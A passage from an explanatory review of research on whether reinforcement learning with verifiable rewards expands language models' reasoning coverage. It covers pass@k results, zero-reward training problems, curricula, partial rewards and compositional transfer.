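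| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| CodeContests | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% | 60.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7% | 46.0% | 100% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% | 67.0% |

Math coverage fell in seven of nine comparisons on MATH500 and the two AIME sets, counting a third trained model that started from the fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B-IT. The drop on GPQA-Diamond means little, because its science questions are multiple choice and 1,024 random guesses would solve virtually all of them.

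The AIME changes are also weak evidence. After math RL, the Qwen model no longer solved two problems from the 2024 exam, but the starting model had solved one of them only three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once. On the 2025 exam, the trained model solved two problems that the starting model had not, one of them once and the other 24 times. Only the change on that last problem looks like more than luck, and neither exam's overall change is statistically significant.

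Some changes on individual problems are much too large to be luck. One CodeContests problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a long list. The starting model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts (37%), in at least one case by sorting the list first. After training on math and code, the model failed all 1,024 times because every program it wrote was too slow. The starting model's successes weren't guesses, so the model did become less reliable on this problem.

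The gain on BoxNet is equally clear. Before training, the Gemma model failed one puzzle in all 1,024 attempts, which puts its success rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. After training, it succeeded 749 times. The puzzle required moving one box to a neighbouring square before delivering all three. In the pair of answers that Cheng and colleagues compared, the starting model delivered only one box. The RL training used only math problems, so the improvement must have transferred from them.

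BoxNet also had the most room for improvement of the six benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues conclude that substantial expansion generally appears where the starting model's coverage is low. This would help explain why studies that rely on familiar math benchmarks often find a loss.

### What lost coverage means

Wu and colleagues prove that idealized reweighting can't lower pass@k on any problem, because it makes every correct answer more likely. If pass@k does fall in practice, training must also have moved probability away from some correct answers. That could happen because training on one problem changes the model's preferences on another, as in Cheng and colleagues' transfer model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* instead emphasizes small samples. If a model has both a right and a wrong approach to a problem, a few rollouts can lead it to commit to the wrong one.

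Lost coverage is thus evidence that training makes models forget, or at least makes some solutions much harder to sample. It doesn't show that training adds nothing, because the change in total coverage is the number of problems gained minus the number lost. On BoxNet, the Gemma model's pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3% while its coverage rose from 16 problems to 30. It produced 2,819 fewer correct answers to the problems it could already solve, but 1,011 correct answers to 14 others. It would still have gained those 14 if it had lost enough of the original problems for total coverage to fall.

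The size of the loss also depends on the training method. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, once with DAPO and once with supervised fine-tuning, and compared coverage at 256 attempts. Fine-tuning maintained or increased coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four and increased it on the two AIME sets. On Minerva, DAPO led fine-tuning by 41% to 36% at one attempt, but at 256 attempts its coverage was 55%, compared with 67% for fine-tuning and 63% for the starting model.

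Changing the RL recipe can also help. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) has smaller, weaker models write the beginnings of some solutions, which steers the main model towards approaches it rarely tries. In most settings, this method beat ordinary RLVR, and its advantage grew with k.

### New strategies in a small sample

Cheng and colleagues also looked for new ways of solving problems. For each of 240 questions, they took 16 answers from Qwen3-14B-Base and 16 from its math-trained version. A language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, described the main strategy of each answer and then grouped the descriptions without being told which model had written which answer. A second model checked the groupings.

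Training reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 487 of the trained model's 3,840 answers, or 12.7%, used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. In one coding problem about finding patterns that occur close together, all 16 of the starting model's programs compared every pair of positions, while eleven of the trained model's programs used binary search, which is faster.

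Sixteen answers are too few to show that a strategy is new. A strategy that the starting model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from all 16, and one that it uses 1% of the time has an 85% chance. Even for the binary search example, the starting model's rate could be as high as 17%. Suppose training raises a strategy's rate from 5% to 50%. On 44% of such questions, the strategy will be absent from the starting model's 16 answers, so about half of the trained model's answers will seem to use something new, although training has only made an existing strategy more common.

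A second set of 16 answers from the starting model would also contain some strategies missing from the first, so 12.7% should be compared with the share of second-set answers that use such strategies. Larger samples would help more, and Cheng and colleagues had already drawn 1,024 answers per problem on five of the six benchmarks used in the strategy analysis. If a strategy were missing from all 1,024, the starting model would probably use it in fewer than 0.3% of its answers.

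## Can training succeed where the starting model almost never does?

Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail. With 16 rollouts per visit, a problem that the model solves once in a million attempts gives a training signal only about once in 62,500 visits. Unless practice on other problems helps, plain RLVR should not improve the model's success rate on such a problem in any training run of likely length.

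A training curve that stays flat for a long time and then rises is therefore more informative than one that rises smoothly. It isn't decisive, because even when training does sample a rare success, that success can take a long time to become common. How much the rise shows depends on whether compute alone ended the flat stretch or the researchers also added easier problems, partial rewards or hints.

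When a model starts solving a single problem it had always failed, that is weak evidence that training made the problem solvable. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 math problems during training, with 64 attempts at each. In one set of runs, an average of 120 problems went from no successes to at least one, while 116 went the other way. A problem with a steady 1% success rate has a 25% chance of showing no successes in one such test and at least one in the next. Luck is a much less plausible explanation when a whole family of problems improves together and stays solved.

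### How small improvements compound

The table extends the earlier example of a 20-step solution. The model must get every step right and has the same independent chance of success on each.

| Success rate per step | Success rate on all 20 steps | Chance of a success in 16 rollouts | Pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.002% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 1 in 27,000 | 0.06% | 4% |
| 70% | 1 in 1,250 | 1.3% | 56% |
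| 80% | 1.2% | 17% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 12% | 87% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 82% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

At 50% per step, training only on 20-step problems would make no progress. But the model solves a five-step problem 3% of the time, so about 40% of its groups of 16 rollouts would include a success. If practice on five-step problems raised its reliability to 80% per step, it would start to earn rewards on 20-step problems too. The learning curve for the 20-step problems would be flat for a long time and then rise steeply, even though the model could do each step half the time from the start.

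*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* predicts plateaus and jumps that arise in much the same way. The paper also explains why training for longer may not help. Until the model can reliably write long correct solutions, most of its few rewards come from lucky guesses that reach the right answer despite mistakes, and it learns nothing consistent from them.

The argument holds only if the long problem uses the same steps as the short ones and the model can choose the right next step, and neither condition is guaranteed.

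### What gets training started

Several groups have trained models on problems that the models almost never solved at first. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) had a fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model find paths through star-shaped graphs with ten branches of ten points each. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) introduced DELTA, a set of programming tasks, in *RL Grokking Recipe*. In one family of these tasks, a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model had to use a language invented for the benchmark to write programs that recognize patterns on colored tapes.

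In other experiments, researchers also controlled what the model saw in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained models with 100 million parameters on word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* did the same with puzzles about rewriting strings of letters. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* instead used five existing models and competition math.

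| Task | Starting model's success | Help during training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-branch graphs | No rewards in plain runs of up to 1,000 iterations | Equal number of graphs with five branches of five points | About 85% solved |
| Tape programs | 0% at 128 attempts on 100 problems | Credit for passing some tests, then only for passing all | Under 1% for about 450 steps, then nearly 100% |
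| Word problems with 15 to 20 operations | Near 0% at 128 attempts | 200,000 training samples with 11 to 14 operations | Higher pass@128 |
| Two hardest levels of letter puzzles | 0% at 1,024 attempts on 32 problems | Easier puzzles, over more than 12,000 iterations | Solutions within 16 attempts |
| Competition math | 538 failures at 256 attempts, across five models | 20 to 43 worked solutions before each of three RL rounds | 226 of the 538 solved within 256 attempts |

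None of these results came from compute alone. On the graphs, plain RL stayed at zero, and so did three methods that other researchers had designed for sparse rewards. Prakash and Buvanesh ran two of those methods for about five times as long as the others, but neither succeeded.

### Easier problems

The graph experiment fits the compounding argument well. On a ten-branch graph, a model that picked a branch at random and followed it without a mistake would be right one time in ten. The starting model did worse than that, so it must also have had trouble following branches. It could practise this on smaller graphs. Prakash and Buvanesh report that a model trained only on five-branch graphs went on to solve about 65% of the ten-branch ones.

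But easier problems help only if the model learns habits from them that also work on harder ones. When the researchers added graphs with only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer. When they added graphs with five very short branches, it learned to look up the answer directly and didn't backtrack on the larger graphs. Neither mixture helped with the ten-branch graphs. Combining all the sizes worked, so developers may not need to know in advance which problems will help.

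Zhang and colleagues found that the gains also depend on the difficulty of the training problems. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved coverage even on problems with 15 to 20, which weren't in that training set. Training on problems within the pretraining range raised pass@1 on familiar problems but not pass@128. A solution counted only if every step was right, so lucky guesses can't explain the gains.

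RL still depended on what the model had seen in pretraining. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of pretraining data made up of simple two-operation problems in a particular setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When the share was zero or 0.1%, RL failed to carry skills over to that setting. At 1%, the model could learn to solve problems there with as many as 20 operations. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found a related pattern on a test of school math, where models with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterwards.

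Combining skills may be the hardest part. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests three kinds of transfer with generated math problems. Exploratory problems are harder versions of the training problems, compositional problems combine two skills the model practised separately, and transformative problems need a different method from the one it practised. The researchers trained a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems for each setting.

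Exploratory transfer, to harder problems of the same type, was often good. On logic-grid puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the difficulty levels used in training and by 53 points at the next level up. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. But on the hardest greatest-common-factor problems, accuracy stayed at 3% after training on the four easier levels.

In most OMEGA settings, accuracy on compositional problems, which combine two skills, rose by only a few points, even when accuracy on each separate skill rose a lot. If success depended only on independent steps, a model that solved each of two kinds of problem 70% of the time would solve their combination about half the time. But working out how to combine the skills is an additional step that the model hadn't practised. Accuracy on transformative problems mostly stayed near zero, and in one setting it fell by 30 points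 from about 70%.

In OMEGA, the model never trained on these harder problems, and the researchers measured accuracy rather than coverage at large k, so the results don't show that RL can't teach them. OMEGA's results also don't hold for every domain. On DELTA's bouncing-ball simulation tasks, a model that practised skills separately went from near zero to 60–70% on combinations of them. Sun, Cao and colleagues suggest that combining parts of a program is easier than combining mathematical strategies. They also used a newer model and six times as many training problems, so the domain may not be the only reason for the difference. As in OMEGA, the model stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different solution.

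### Partial rewards

The tape programs are the clearest example of a flat stretch followed by a jump. The starting model failed at least 12,800 times on the test problems, so its average success rate was below about 0.02% with 95% confidence. Plain GRPO made no progress. Giving credit for each test a program passed helped at first, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test.

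Sun, Cao and colleagues then rewarded only programs that passed every test. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before rising suddenly to nearly 100%.

The flat stretch probably included some successes, though. Each step used 768 rollouts, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would have produced about 35 correct programs over 450 steps. Once the partial rewards had made success that common, ordinary reweighting could have produced the later improvement. We therefore need to explain how the warm-up got the model to that point. The warm-up rewarded partly correct programs, which the starting model could already write, and so moved the model towards programs it almost never wrote.

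Practice on related tasks could replace the partial rewards, but only if the tasks were similar enough. Training on one family of pattern-matching problems led to near-complete mastery of the tape programs. Training on a similarly difficult family that involved comparing numbers didn't help.

Partial rewards don't always work. On a harder family of tape problems, the model passed slightly more individual tests but never wrote a fully correct program. In the graph experiment, Prakash and Buvanesh used stronger models to score individual steps. At least half of the steps then received a useful signal, but the model solved none of the ten-branch graphs, and its answers often degenerated into repetition.

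The failure to learn when every sampled answer is wrong is partly due to GRPO, since a different algorithm can learn from wrong answers alone. Zhu and colleagues vary the penalty for each wrong answer according to how uncertain the model was near the start of that answer. They report that this improved pass@256 by 10 points on AIME 2024 (three problems) and 6.6 points on AIME 2025 (two problems).

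### Hints from a stronger model

In each round of the curriculum study, researchers sample the current model 256 times per problem to find those it rarely or never solves. They fine-tune it on a teacher model's worked solutions to a few of these problems, then run GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. After three rounds, average pass@256 had risen by 9.8 points, whereas plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

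There are very few worked solutions, but they still bring in reasoning from outside the model. The curriculum study compares only the starting models, plain RLVR and the full method. It doesn't test the worked solutions without RL, or the choice of problems without the worked solutions, so we can't tell which part produced the gain.

The gain may also be overstated. One starting model, an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned for long reasoning, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems in one attempt and only 17% in 256 attempts. He et al. measured about 30% in one attempt for a much smaller DeepSeek model. The test may have cut off long answers or misread their format. If so, some of the improvement could come from learning to finish answers properly.

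The problem counts are also inconsistent. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the published coverage scores imply 53 unsolved problems at the start, but the study's count is 86. The other four models solved 173 of the 452 problems they had initially failed, which is still a large share, though luck could account for some of it.

### Shortcuts that pretraining never showed

With most language models, nobody can check whether a seemingly new method was in the pretraining data. The letter puzzles avoid this problem because the model saw only one rule at a time in pretraining. To solve a puzzle, it must apply known rules to shrink a string to a single target letter. Answers are limited to 256 tokens, too few for a step-by-step solution to the harder puzzles, so the model has to combine several rule applications into one.

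During RL, valid combined steps became more common from around iteration 5,000 and overtook single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500. The model eventually solved puzzles two levels harder than any in its training set. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful answers improved results faster at first, but the gains then levelled off. That method copies everything in a successful answer, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO strengthens a type of step only if it is more common in right answers than in wrong answers to the same puzzle.

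This is good evidence that RL can build a method that pretraining never demonstrated, but weaker evidence that the starting model had no trace of the method. With 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, the starting model solved 3 of 16 puzzles that were one step too long for the token limit and 1 of 16 that were two steps too long. It must therefore have taken occasional shortcuts already, valid or not, and puzzles of these two lengths made up 40% of the training set. The token limit also created the difficulty. With room for longer answers, the starting model might have solved many of the puzzles one rule at a time.

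The order of the simple steps in the pretraining data also mattered. RL produced many more shortcuts when the data contained long runs of shrinking steps. Few shortcuts developed when a similar number of shrinking steps were scattered among other steps.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* repeats the test with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logic circuits within 128 tokens. After fine-tuning taught it to remove one logic gate at a time, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing difficulty levels, with only 16 attempts each. Every solution used a valid combined step.

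The model also correctly applied a shortcut it had never needed in training, but that closely resembled ones it had practised, to 7 of 9 circuits. It never used a structurally different shortcut on the 11 circuits that called for one. The new skill was therefore more than memorized strings, but it didn't extend far.

### A new ability or a very high ceiling?

In practical terms, a model that goes from no successes in 12,800 attempts to a success rate of nearly 100% has gained an ability, because nobody could have got useful work out of the starting model by sampling it more.

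The same results are compatible with a finite but very high ceiling. In the 20-step example, ten million attempts would almost certainly include a success. On this reading, RL makes existing steps reliable and combines them, and progress ends when no combination of those steps solves the next problem. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) draws a similar distinction, treating pass@k as one measure of access to complete solutions rather than a full account of what the starting model can support.

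No experiment can refute such a ceiling unless its defenders say in advance which steps count as existing and how rare those steps may be. Otherwise, they could always break a new solution into smaller pieces, down to single tokens, until each piece was familiar.

With those terms fixed, researchers could test the two readings without sampling millions of complete solutions by giving the starting model a correct partial solution and measuring how often it gets the next step right. In the 20-step example, 100 attempts at each step would take only 2,000 samples and would show that the model could already do each step. For the letter puzzles, researchers could show the starting model a string where a shortcut applies and count how often it uses the shortcut.

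If every step in the trained model's solutions is reasonably common in the starting model, the high-ceiling reading explains the result. The case for a new ability would be much stronger if an essential step never appeared in, say, 100,000 attempts from the right starting point, but became routine after RL without hints from a stronger model. Researchers would also need to check the training rollouts for where that step first appeared and which rewards strengthened it.
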